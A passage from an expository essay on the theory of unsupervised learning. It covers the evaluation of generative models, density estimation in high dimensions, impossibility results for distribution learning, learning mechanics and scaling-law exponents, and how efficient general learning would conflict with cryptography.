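LeCun has now settled on a principle, but it rules out log loss, the measure that the compression view depends on. Two well-developed theories of unsupervised learning therefore differ on what the learner should try to do.

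### Likelihood, samples and usefulness

The disagreement matters more because a model that does well by one measure need not do well by the others. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed this in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* by comparing three ways of judging a model of images. The first is log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to new data, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The second is how realistic the model's samples look, and the third is how well the model serves an application such as classification.

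Let p be an excellent model of small colour photographs and q a model that outputs random noise. Build a new model that uses p 1% of the time and q the other 99%:

m(x) = 0.01·p(x) + 0.99·q(x)

Nearly everything this model generates is noise. But neither term can be negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01·p(x), and taking logarithms gives

ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100

The mixture's log-likelihood on any image is therefore at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (6.6 bits), below that of p. Each photograph in this example has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If p uses 3 bits per number, it encodes a photograph in about 9,200 bits, and the mixture uses at most 6.6 bits more, an increase of 0.07%. Theis and colleagues note that rival models of such images can differ by thousands of nats. A loss of 4.6 nats would be even harder to notice on a larger image.

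This is the dominance property from the proof of Solomonoff's theorem. It bounds the error in a mixture's predictions but not in its samples, because the starting weights determine what the mixture generates.

The reverse case is a model that stores its training photographs and outputs one of them at random, with noise too faint to see. Its samples look perfect, but it assigns almost no probability to any photograph it hasn't stored. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 256, and a new photograph differs from the nearest stored one by 30 levels in every pixel value. The model's log loss on the new photograph is then about 1.4 million nats, compared with 17,000 for a model that outputs pure random noise.

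These two tricks also work together. If the stored photographs replace the noise in the mixture, the model produces convincing pictures 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood still drops by at most 4.6 nats. Anyone with a good density model can therefore make its samples look realistic with little loss in log-likelihood, without making it any better at modeling new images.

Bad samples don't make a model useless, either. Suppose the noisy mixture has to classify a photograph, and each component has its own opinion about the label. By Bayes' rule, the weight on p's opinion is

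α = 1 / (1 + 99·q(x)/p(x))

For a real photograph, p(x) may exceed q(x) by a factor of e^1,000 or more, so α is practically 1. The mixture classifies as well as p does, although 99% of its samples are noise.

Most training objectives lead to the same answer only with unlimited data and a model family that contains the true distribution. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell curve, which was too simple a model, to data from a mixture of several. Minimising KL divergence gave a wide curve that covered all the data and also the empty space between clusters. Two other common objectives gave a narrow curve that covered one cluster and missed the rest. A compression program needs the wide curve because it has to encode every image it receives. A program that fills in a missing patch of a photograph may need only one plausible answer, so the narrow curve could suit it better.

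The problem became practical with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN generates images but doesn't provide their probabilities. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes the usual workaround, which places a small bell curve on each of many generated samples and scores test images with the resulting density. Theis and colleagues tested this score on handwritten digits. A GAN scored 225, and real training images, which come from the true distribution, scored 243. A crude program that only repeated 10,000 averaged digits scored 313, so researchers who relied on this score could have preferred it to the true distribution, even though the program's true log-likelihood was minus infinity.

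Theis and colleagues concluded that no one loss function suits every purpose, and that people should test a generative model on its intended application. This is strong evidence against a single goal for unsupervised learning, but it doesn't show that each separate goal lacks a measure. For instance, a person looking at samples would be fooled by the stored photographs, but log-likelihood on new images immediately reveals the problem.

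### Whether the fault lies in sampling

Defenders of log loss reply that the noisy mixture is a good model with a bad sampler. With the numbers above, the mixture makes each realistic photograph about 2^15,000 times more probable than each noise image. A program could draw 1,000 samples and keep the most probable one. The chance that at least one sample comes from p is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, so the program would almost always return a realistic picture.

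Picking the most probable output works for this example, but it can produce atypical results. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. Similarly, the most probable photographs may be plain, such as a clear sky. A sampler has to balance realism against variety, and log loss alone doesn't determine the right balance.

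Results from later systems mostly supported the defenders. At the time of LeCun's remark, CIO reported that human evaluators mistook a Facebook system's generated pictures for real ones 40% of the time. Image generators now routinely make pictures that people can't tell from photographs, and language models trained on log loss write fluent text. The noisy mixture hasn't turned out to be a common problem. For text, a likely reason is that a mixture that usually wrote gibberish would incur most of its 4.6 nats of extra loss in the first few tokens of each real document, before the evidence ruled the gibberish out, so training would have an obvious error to correct there.

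But developers haven't relied on log loss alone. They often adjust a language model's sampler to favour the likelier tokens, which makes the output less random. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture in small steps. Researchers found that changing how much each step counted in training produced better-looking pictures, though it slightly reduced likelihood. Even so, log loss has proved a much better guide than the noisy mixture suggested.

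The success of image generators also counts against LeCun's broader claim that generative prediction fails on images and video. LeCun replies that making videos and understanding the world are different goals. In a September 2026 keynote, published in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he called for systems that predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. How realistic a video looks doesn't prove whether its generator could do this, as the classification example showed for blurry output.

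### The cost of learning an arbitrary density

Even if everyone agreed to model the distribution of the data, doing so could take an impractical amount of data. This could happen if all we know about the density, which gives the probability per unit of volume at each point, is that it has smoothness 2, meaning that its second derivatives are bounded.

A simple way to estimate the density at a point is to count the samples in a small region of width h around it. The density varies within the region, which causes an error proportional to h² because the linear changes on opposite sides of the point cancel. The count also varies by chance, and that error shrinks relative to the estimate with the square root of the number of samples in the region.

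To halve the first error, we must shrink h by a factor of √2. In d dimensions the region's volume then falls by a factor of 2^(d/2), so we need that many times more data just to keep the same number of samples in it. To halve the chance error as well, we need four times as many samples in the region. Halving the total error therefore multiplies the data by

4 · 2^(d/2) = 2^(2 + d/2)

| Dimensions | Extra data needed to halve the error |
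| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 128 times |
| 36 | about 1 million times |
| 1,000 | 2^502, or about 10^151 times |

A better method can't avoid this, because the lowest achievable worst-case error over all densities of this smoothness shrinks at the same rate. This problem, called the curse of dimensionality, appears even in very small images. A 6-by-6 black-and-white patch has only 36 dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour photograph, yet Theis and colleagues found that estimates built from small bell curves stayed far from the true log-likelihood of such patches, even with a very large number of samples.

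The usual reply is that real data are highly structured. Suppose one observation consists of 1,000 daily temperatures, and each depends only on the previous day's. The density over all 1,000 is then a product of factors that each involve at most two temperatures. By the formula above, halving the error in each two-temperature factor takes 8 times the data, not 2^502 times. Images are also structured, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and objects have edges and recurring shapes.

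Working image generators are good evidence for this reply. If photographs followed an arbitrary smooth density in thousands of dimensions, no feasible amount of training data would have been enough. But their success only shows that some helpful structure exists. A guarantee needs a specific assumption that people can state and check, such as the one about temperatures. Solomonoff's theorem assumes that the source has a short program, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. But no computer can run Solomonoff's method, and if standard cryptography is secure, there are sources with short programs that no fast method can learn.

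### No counterpart to the VC dimension

The theory of classification has a good way to state how much structure is enough. The bound derived earlier used the number of functions in a class, so it is useless if the class is infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, replaces that number. A class of yes-or-no rules shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

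The rules "approve the loan if income is above t", one for each threshold t, can label a single applicant either way. With two applicants, no threshold approves the poorer and rejects the richer, so the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many rules. A class of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Getting within ε of the best rule's error, with failure probability δ, then takes (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant factor.

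Lechner and Ben-David (2023) proved in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* that no similar number exists for classes of distributions. In their setting, the learner knows a class Q of distributions over the whole numbers and receives independent samples from one unknown member. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a distribution that gives every event a probability within ε of the true one. Let m(ε, δ) be the number of samples it needs. The class is learnable if m(ε, δ) is finite for every positive ε and δ.

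What they ruled out is any way of assigning each learnable class a whole number d(Q), and each unlearnable class infinity, so that a single function f satisfies

m(ε, δ) ≤ f(d(Q), ε, δ)

for every learnable class. The function f can be as large as anyone likes, and the theorem still holds.

Lechner and Ben-David's proof uses distributions with a simple part that has most of the probability and a complicated part that has the rest. With probability 92%, a draw is 0. Otherwise it is a random member of an unknown subset of the numbers from 1 to 4 trillion. A learner that always answers "the outcome is 0" has an error of only 8% without seeing any data. But they show that reducing the error to 1%, with a failure probability of 1/7, takes at least a trillion samples.

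They combine many such collections, with ever lighter and more complicated parts, into a class that is learnable but needs more and more data as the required error shrinks. They can make this need grow as fast as they like. If a dimension existed, each of its values (1, 2, 3 and so on) would limit how fast the need for data could grow. For any list of such limits, they can construct a learnable class whose need for data eventually exceeds every one of them, so no value of the dimension fits it.

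Lechner and Ben-David also ruled out a more modest kind of test, which would only separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones. The VC dimension provides such a test for classification. A class is unlearnable exactly when it shatters sets of every size, and finitely many of its rules are enough to prove that it shatters a set of a given size. For classes of distributions, no countable list of properties can provide such a test if each property must be provable from a finite piece of the class. Given any such list, one can take a series of unlearnable classes whose complicated parts carry less and less probability, and pick a finite piece from the series to prove each property. Together these pieces form a class that has every property on the list but is still learnable, because only finitely many of them matter at any given accuracy.

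Despite these theorems, any finite class of distributions is learnable, and Lechner and Ben-David quote a bound low enough to be practical. With a million candidates and a failure probability of 1%, about 27,000 samples are enough to get within 0.1 of the true distribution, if it is among the candidates. Many infinite classes are learnable too, and researchers can prove bounds for particular families one at a time. The theorems also don't exclude a measure that gives a separate number for each level of accuracy.

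Supervised learning shares this limitation. Lechner and Ben-David prove the same two impossibility results for learning functions with numerical outputs, such as predicting a borrower's income from labelled examples, yet statisticians have useful guarantees for many particular classes of these functions. Because there is no universal dimension, a theory of distribution learning has to specify the kind of distribution it covers. For photographs and text, nobody has yet given a description that is both accurate and simple enough to support a strong guarantee.

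## The view that an experimental science of learning is forming

The arguments so far concern what learners could achieve in principle. A third group of researchers studies one kind of learner, the neural network, and measures what happens as it trains. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the case for this approach in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They concede that understanding of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, "remains primitive". Developers found its training methods largely by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work. But Simon and colleagues think a quantitative theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics because it resembles branches of physics such as classical and statistical mechanics.

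In gradient descent, the basic training method, every parameter moves a small step down the slope of the loss. The parameters therefore follow a path, as a moving object does, and the slope acts like a force. Experimenters know the network's design, the data, the loss and the update rule, and they can record every parameter at every step. Training is still hard to understand because billions of parameters affect one another. Physicists have the same problem with a gas, yet they can predict its pressure without following each molecule.

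Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions. Networks often become easier to analyse when their width or depth goes to infinity. A few simple laws describe large-scale quantities such as the loss. Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change with network size. Finally, different systems often behave alike. For instance, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, and separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations.

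Simon and colleagues set high standards for a finished theory. It should start from the equations of training and make numerical claims that hold up in simple, repeatable experiments. It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together, simply enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and have clearly stated limits. These standards overlap with the four tests, but Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case guarantees. They also take the training objective as given, so their theory doesn't settle what objective unsupervised learning should use.

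### The stability limit

How large a step can gradient descent take? Suppose the loss depends on one parameter x and equals ½ax², where a is the curvature. The slope at x is ax, so a step of size η gives

new x = x − η·ax = (1 − ηa)·x

If a is 20 and η is 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8. The parameter jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, but the jumps shrink, and after 20 steps x is about 1% of its starting value. If η is 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, and after 20 steps x is 38 times its starting value. Gradient descent converges only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be below 2/η.

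With many parameters, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. If the loss is quadratic, training can diverge when the curvature in even one direction exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. The cautious approach would be to choose a step size small enough to keep the sharpness below this limit.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) discovered in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that real networks don't behave this way. They trained a small network on 5,000 images with a step size η of 0.01, so the limit, 2/η, was 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and after about 215 more steps the loss jumped. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, though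 unevenly. Across several network designs and step sizes, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above it.

Cohen and colleagues also cut the step size during training, after a network had settled at a sharpness of 200. This raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new limit, which is good evidence that the step size controls the sharpness.

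A simple example suggests why training doesn't diverge. Let the loss be ½sx², where the curvature s is itself a parameter. With a step size of 0.1, x swings back and forth more and more widely if s is above 20. The slope of the loss with respect to s is ½x², so wider swings make gradient descent lower s faster. If s starts at 21, the swings grow, and when x reaches 2, a step lowers s by 0.2. Once s falls below 20, the swings shrink, and the rest of the loss can push s up again. Simon and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Damian and others with a general version of this explanation. It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place, and nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

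The 2/η law also doesn't carry over directly to the pretraining of language models, because Cohen and colleagues calculated each step from the entire training set, while developers normally use a small random batch of examples. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, although the step size and batch size still strongly influence it.

### Strong patterns come first

The stability limit describes how training proceeds but not what the network learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out completely what a very simple network learns. The network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another. It can represent only linear relationships, which a single matrix could also represent, but the second matrix changes how it learns.

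Consider one input and one output, with a weight a in the first layer and b in the second. The correct output is s times the input, so training should make ab equal to s. The loss is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

change in a = b(s − ab)

change in b = a(s − ab)

Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. When both are tiny, almost nothing happens. As they grow, they speed each other up, until ab approaches s and the remaining error becomes small. If the weights start out equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate 2u(s − u), which produces an S-shaped curve. The time u takes to reach half its final value is

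t = (1/2s)·ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

where u₀ is its starting value. Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, a pattern's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength s.

Suppose one pattern has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The strong pattern is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at time 3.45. At time 1.5, the network has learned 98% of the strong pattern and 2% of the weak one. The loss would drop suddenly, plateau for a long time and then drop again, although the training rule never changed.

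A full network has many inputs and outputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength. With suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern independently, following the equation above. Saxe and colleagues tested the solution on 32 items with 1,000 features each, related like species in a family tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights roughly followed the predicted curves. A nonlinear network did too, but they warned that this match probably depends on the problem.

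Those networks learned from given answers. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found the same behaviour in a self-supervised method. They studied a close relative of word2vec, the program that LeCun treated as an exception among unsupervised methods. Word2vec adjusts the embeddings of words so that they reflect which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with a polynomial approximation and chose weights for the word pairs that simplify the mathematics. Training then amounts to approximating a table that has one entry for each pair of words:

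M(i, j) = 2·(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. Suppose "doctor" and "hospital" would occur together once in a million pairs if they were independent, but actually do so three times. The entry is then 2·(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. It is 0 for unrelated words and −2 for words that never occur together.

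Short embeddings can't reproduce the whole table. Karkada and colleagues proved that training captures its strongest patterns, as many as fit in the embeddings. If the weights start very small, the model learns these patterns one at a time, strongest first. When they trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the loss fell in steps, and each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. The embeddings scored about as well as word2vec's on standard tests. One test is completing analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", which the training objective doesn't directly reward.

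For this one method, the result nearly meets all four tests. The goal is explicit, the method runs on an ordinary computer, and the calculation uses word counts that anyone can check, with no assumptions about how people produce text. The calculation predicts what the model learns and when. But the method ignores word order within each stretch of text, and the exact solution depends on the special weights. A transformer is nonlinear in its inputs and parameters, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general framework covers such networks.

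### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Before training, developers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the step size, or learning rate. A value that is good for a small network can be bad for a large one, and repeated trials at full size are very expensive.

Arithmetic explains part of the problem. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 100 inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Starting weights of about 1/√100 = 0.1 therefore keep the sum near 1. But a training step shifts all the weights in directions that help, so their effects add up instead of canceling. If each weight moves by 0.001, the sum can change by 0.1. In a unit with 10,000 inputs, the same shift can change the sum by 10, which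 would swamp the original sum.

The remedy is to shrink the steps as the width grows. For a training method that moves each weight by about the learning rate, the rate for these weights should be inversely proportional to the width. If a rate of 0.004 works best at width 256, the corresponding rate at width 8,192 is 0.004/32 = 0.000125.

The Maximal Update Parameterisation, or μP, gives rules of this kind for every layer. Simon and colleagues describe the theory behind it, which writes each learning rate as

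η = η₀·(width)^c

and asks which exponents c still give useful training at infinite width. All the choices that neither explode nor do nothing lead to one of two outcomes. In one, the network's internal features stay frozen at their random starting values, and only the way it combines them changes. In the other, which μP produces, the features themselves adapt to the data. The theory doesn't provide η₀, but developers can find that by testing a small model. If the small model costs a thousandth as much to train as the large one, 50 trials cost only 5% of one full-size run.

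Experiments with transformers on Wikipedia text supported the rule. As the models became wider, the best learning rate fell with the standard settings but stayed almost the same with μP. This is a prediction because researchers choose the learning rate using a small model, before anyone has trained the large one. However, the mathematics covers only the limit of infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at the widths developers use.

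### Scaling laws and how to fit them

Scaling laws are the best-known regularities in deep learning. Each one covers networks of one general design. When data is the limiting factor, a common formula is

L(D) = E + B/D^α

where D is the number of training tokens, E is a floor that more data can't lower, and B and α are constants. On logarithmic axes, the excess loss L − E is a straight line with slope −α.

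To fit the formula, researchers train several models on different amounts of data. They try many values of E, subtract each from the measured losses, and keep the value that makes the logarithmic plot straightest. Suppose that training on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens gives losses of 4.00, 3.42 and 3.00 bits per token. If the floor E is 2.0, the excess losses are 2.00, 1.42 and 1.00. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the excess loss by about 0.71, so α is about 0.15. The table compares this fit with a formula that has no floor.

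| Training tokens | Measured loss | Floor of 2.0 | No floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| 100 million | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 billion | | 2.71 | 2.59 |
| 1 trillion | | 2.36 | 1.94 |

Both formulas match the three measurements to within 0.03 bits, but their forecasts for a trillion tokens differ by 0.42 bits. Reliable extrapolation needs precise measurements over a wide range. With such measurements, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

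The exponent α determines how much more data a model needs to reduce its excess loss by a given factor. With an α of 0.15, halving the excess loss takes about 100 times as much data. For most of the history of scaling laws, researchers could measure this exponent but could not derive it for real text.

### Deriving the exponent from text

*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to Simon and colleagues by a researcher in the field, argues that correctly deriving the exponent would suggest that theorists have found the right concepts, because this single number combines the effects of the data, the network and the training method.

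Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made such a prediction for training with limited data. They used two measurements of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. At a distance of n tokens, its strength is roughly proportional to n^(−β). A model can learn this correlation only if it stands out from the chance variation in the training data, which is proportional to 1/√P for P training tokens. Leaving out constants, the longest useful distance n* therefore satisfies

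(n*)^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so n* = P^(1/(2β))

The other measurement is how much extra context helps. When a predictor can see the previous n tokens, the entropy of the next token exceeds its eventual floor by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). If a network makes good use of all the context up to n*, its excess loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), and substituting for n* gives

α = γ/(2β)

For example, in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. With these values, a hundred times more data extends the useful context about 14-fold, which cuts the excess loss to 43% of its previous value.

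Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on TinyStories and on Wikipedia articles, and compared the measured exponents with their formula.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted α | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α, all points used | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

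The match is impressive because they didn't adjust any constant to fit the learning curves. Their prediction also passed a more detailed test. They plotted a separate learning curve for each context length and rescaled the axes using only β and γ. The curves had been far apart, but after rescaling they fell approximately onto one another.

The prediction is still imprecise for Wikipedia, where the range of exponents means that halving the excess loss could take from 65 to about 400 times as much data. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifted downwards as the researchers included larger training sets. They had expected the formula to fail once the useful context approached the longest context the models could process.

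A deeper limitation is that the formula can only be used after training a good model on the text. To measure γ, they estimated the entropies from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count how often every long context occurs. Several different kinds of model gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The formula also gives α without B or E, so it can't predict a loss on its own. In these experiments the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time.

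Other derivations start from Zipf's law, the rule that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) links this law to the growth of vocabulary in longer texts, then to the growth of their entropy, and then to the scaling of loss. It states the assumptions behind each step, but Cagnetta and colleagues consider its model of text highly stylised. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) covers a much simpler predictor, which uses only the preceding token. Its formulas use word frequencies measured from real text and closely match the predictor's performance.

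These explanations can't all be the main reason large models scale as they do. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which power laws appeared even though the data, such as random walks on a network of points, had no obvious power-law structure. A power-law curve is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation, much weaker than a correctly predicted exponent.

### What a loss curve leaves out

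Even if we could forecast the loss perfectly, we couldn't tell from it what a model will be able to do. Suppose that predicting text draws on a long list of skills, that the kth skill saves 1/k² bits per token, and that a model learns the skills in order, each one suddenly. The excess loss is then about 1/100 of a bit per token after 100 skills and about 1/200 after 200. It follows a smooth power law in the number of skills, even though the model learned each one abruptly. Learning the 100th skill lowers the loss by only 0.0001 bits per token, too little to notice on the loss curve.

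Michaud and others proposed an account of this kind in 2023, and *Thoughts on learning mechanics* suggests that a theory of the exponents could help test it. If the account is right, a developer could know that the next model's loss will be 2.71 instead of 3.00 without knowing whether the model will be able to do long division. The average loss doesn't show whether a model has such a skill, just as it didn't show the wrong drug dose in the earlier example.

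The solved models do better here because they predict the order of learning as well as the total loss. Karkada and colleagues could calculate from word counts which topic their embeddings would learn next. To do the same for a large language model, researchers would need a list of the patterns in its training data and the strength of each. No one has such a list for skills like arithmetic or programming, and it isn't clear that those skills divide into separate patterns.

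### Objections to learning mechanics

Researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades, and the networks they understand best are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes of deep learning are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They agree that a theory of whole language models will take considerable time, but they expect "local theories" of particular parts to be useful in the meantime. Learning-rate transfer supports this expectation, since it works on transformers that nobody can explain as a whole. It doesn't show that the local theories will eventually combine into a theory of the whole model.

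Another complaint is that scaling laws and the stability limit describe what happens without explaining it. Simon and colleagues answer that many physical laws, including those of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke, began as descriptions and were explained later. Likewise, Cohen and colleagues reported the stability limit in 2021, and within a few years theorists could explain why the sharpness stops rising.

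*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field has mostly used its theory to explain facts that people already knew. This criticism is largely fair to the results above. Long plateaus and sudden drops were familiar from simulations before Saxe and colleagues derived them, and Cagnetta and colleagues tested their formula on curves they had measured themselves. Learning-rate transfer is the clearest exception, and the review accepts it as one.

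The review also doubts that practice needs the theory. Engineers told its author that such academic work had not helped them with language models. Simon and colleagues cite scaling laws, which guide how developers divide computing power between model size and data, along with learning-rate transfer and some newer training algorithms. But researchers found the scaling laws through experiments, not theory. The review adds that people could have found the rules for learning rates by experiment or from a simple model. The arithmetic with 100 and 10,000 inputs is indeed very simple, but a short derivation that gives the right rule is still successful theory.

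One commenter on the review suggested that if sophisticated theories of training reveal so little about leading models, the important complexity may lie in the data. The review's author replied that data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues think that theories of both training and data are necessary, and the work on exponents supports this view. Cagnetta and colleagues derived α from the statistics of text, but they had to assume that the network quickly learns to use the context within its range. They expect shallow networks not to meet this condition, and so to learn more slowly from the same text.

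Simon and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved, though this could easily prove wrong. They also argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, even if AI discovers it without human experts.

The review's last objection is that even a complete learning mechanics would not identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, or let anyone audit that network. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and leave the internal mechanisms of individual networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. They place a model's abilities and goals at a third level, comparable to psychology. The review concludes that a theory limited to the physics level would fall short of the "scientific theory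 of deep learning" promised in their title.

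## Whether an ideal that cannot be computed supports methods that can

Unlike learning mechanics, which studies learners that run on real computers, Solomonoff's theorem is about a learner that no computer can run. Whether that ideal supports practical methods depends on which of its guarantees still hold when the learner has limited time.

### Why nobody can run Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's mixture gives a string x a probability equal to the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, explains why no general method can compute that total. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x, and the running total rises towards the true value. But at any moment some programs are still running, and no general method can determine which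 of them will eventually print x and which will run forever, so the running total is only a lower bound.

Suppose a short program prints the ten symbols seen so far, then searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and prints a 1 if the search succeeds. The program's weight counts towards a prediction of 1 only if such a number exists. An exact prediction would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other question that a program could investigate by an endless search.

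Lower bounds also make poor forecasts. The predicted probability of a 1 is the weight of "x followed by 1" divided by the weight of x. If the lower bounds so far are 0.002 for "x followed by 1" and 0.003 for x, the forecast is 2/3, but programs that haven't yet printed anything could raise or lower it.

### What a time limit changes

A time limit removes this obstacle. The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps:

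K^t(x) = min { length(p) : p prints x within t steps }

A computer can find this number by running every program up to a certain length for at most t steps. Solomonoff's guarantee also still holds. A mixture of all programs that respect the limit, weighted by length as before, loses at most K extra bits to any source in the mixture, where K is now the length of the source's shortest program within the limit. Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors doesn't rule this out, because the mixture takes far longer than t steps to compute and so doesn't have to predict sequences as hard to compute as its own forecasts.

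The remaining problem is running time. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need 40 billion years to try them all. A practical method has to be much faster than exhaustive search. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Goldberg and colleagues survey what efficient methods can do. They describe a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima that a fast way to estimate time-bounded complexity would be enough to quickly predict any source with a short, fast program. But such an estimator would also break standard cryptography, which relies on generators that expand a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. The estimator could distinguish these strings from truly random ones, because a million bits grown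 from a 256-bit seed have a time-bounded complexity of perhaps a few thousand bits, while a million truly random bits have a complexity of about a million.

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that classical Kolmogorov complexity "is not by itself an adequate foundation for computational learning". They think a foundation also needs a theory of how hard it is to find short descriptions.

### Five kinds of efficient learning

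To compare the difficulty of different learning tasks, Goldberg and colleagues define five abilities that an efficient general learner might have. They call them "learning paradises", because even the weakest is well beyond any known method. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Extrapolation: after seeing part of a sequence from any source with a short, fast program, the learner predicts the next block with nearly the right probabilities.
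2. Distribution learning: from independent samples of such a source, the learner builds a sampler that closely matches it.
3. Agnostic learning: from labelled examples that may contain errors, the learner predicts new labels almost as well as the best small circuit could.
4. PAC (probably approximately correct) learning with queries: a small circuit produces every label, and the learner can ask for the label of any input it chooses.
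5. Heuristic learning: a fast random process picks the circuit, and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing on average.

A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and it counts as small if the number of gates is at most some fixed power of the number of inputs. Small circuits can express a very broad class of rules, because any efficient program, restricted to inputs of one length, can be rewritten as a small circuit.

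An efficient learner with one of these abilities could be used to build an efficient learner with the next. For example, a list of independent samples is a sequence, and predicting its next item means generating a new sample, so a learner that can extrapolate can also learn distributions. The unsupervised tasks are at the top, which gives some support to Cannell's idea that a label is just another thing to predict. But this ordering also means that any obstacle to heuristic learning is an obstacle to all five.

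### How a general learner would break cryptography

The obstacle comes from pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly. To anyone without the key, it looks completely random, even if they can ask for its value at many inputs. For each key, a small circuit computes the function.

Suppose an efficient heuristic learner exists, and that it predicts such functions correctly 51% of the time. An attacker faces a sealed box that contains either a pseudorandom function with an unknown key or a truly random function, which gives each input an independent coin toss as its answer. The attacker proceeds as follows:

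1. Choose random inputs, ask the box for their values, and give these pairs to the learner as labelled examples.
2. Choose a new random input and ask the learner to predict its value.
3. Ask the box for the true value and check whether the learner was right.

The learner is right 51% of the time if the box contains a pseudorandom function, but only 50% of the time if the function is truly random, because then the examples give no information about its output on a new input. (The new input could repeat an earlier one, but with 128-bit inputs and a million examples the chance is about 3 in 10^33.) Over 100,000 boxes with separate keys, the learner would make about 51,000 correct predictions in the pseudorandom case and 50,000 in the random one. Chance typically shifts the count by only about 160, so the attacker can tell the two cases apart, which means the function was not pseudorandom.

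Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. So if one-way functions exist, none of the five kinds of efficient learning is possible.

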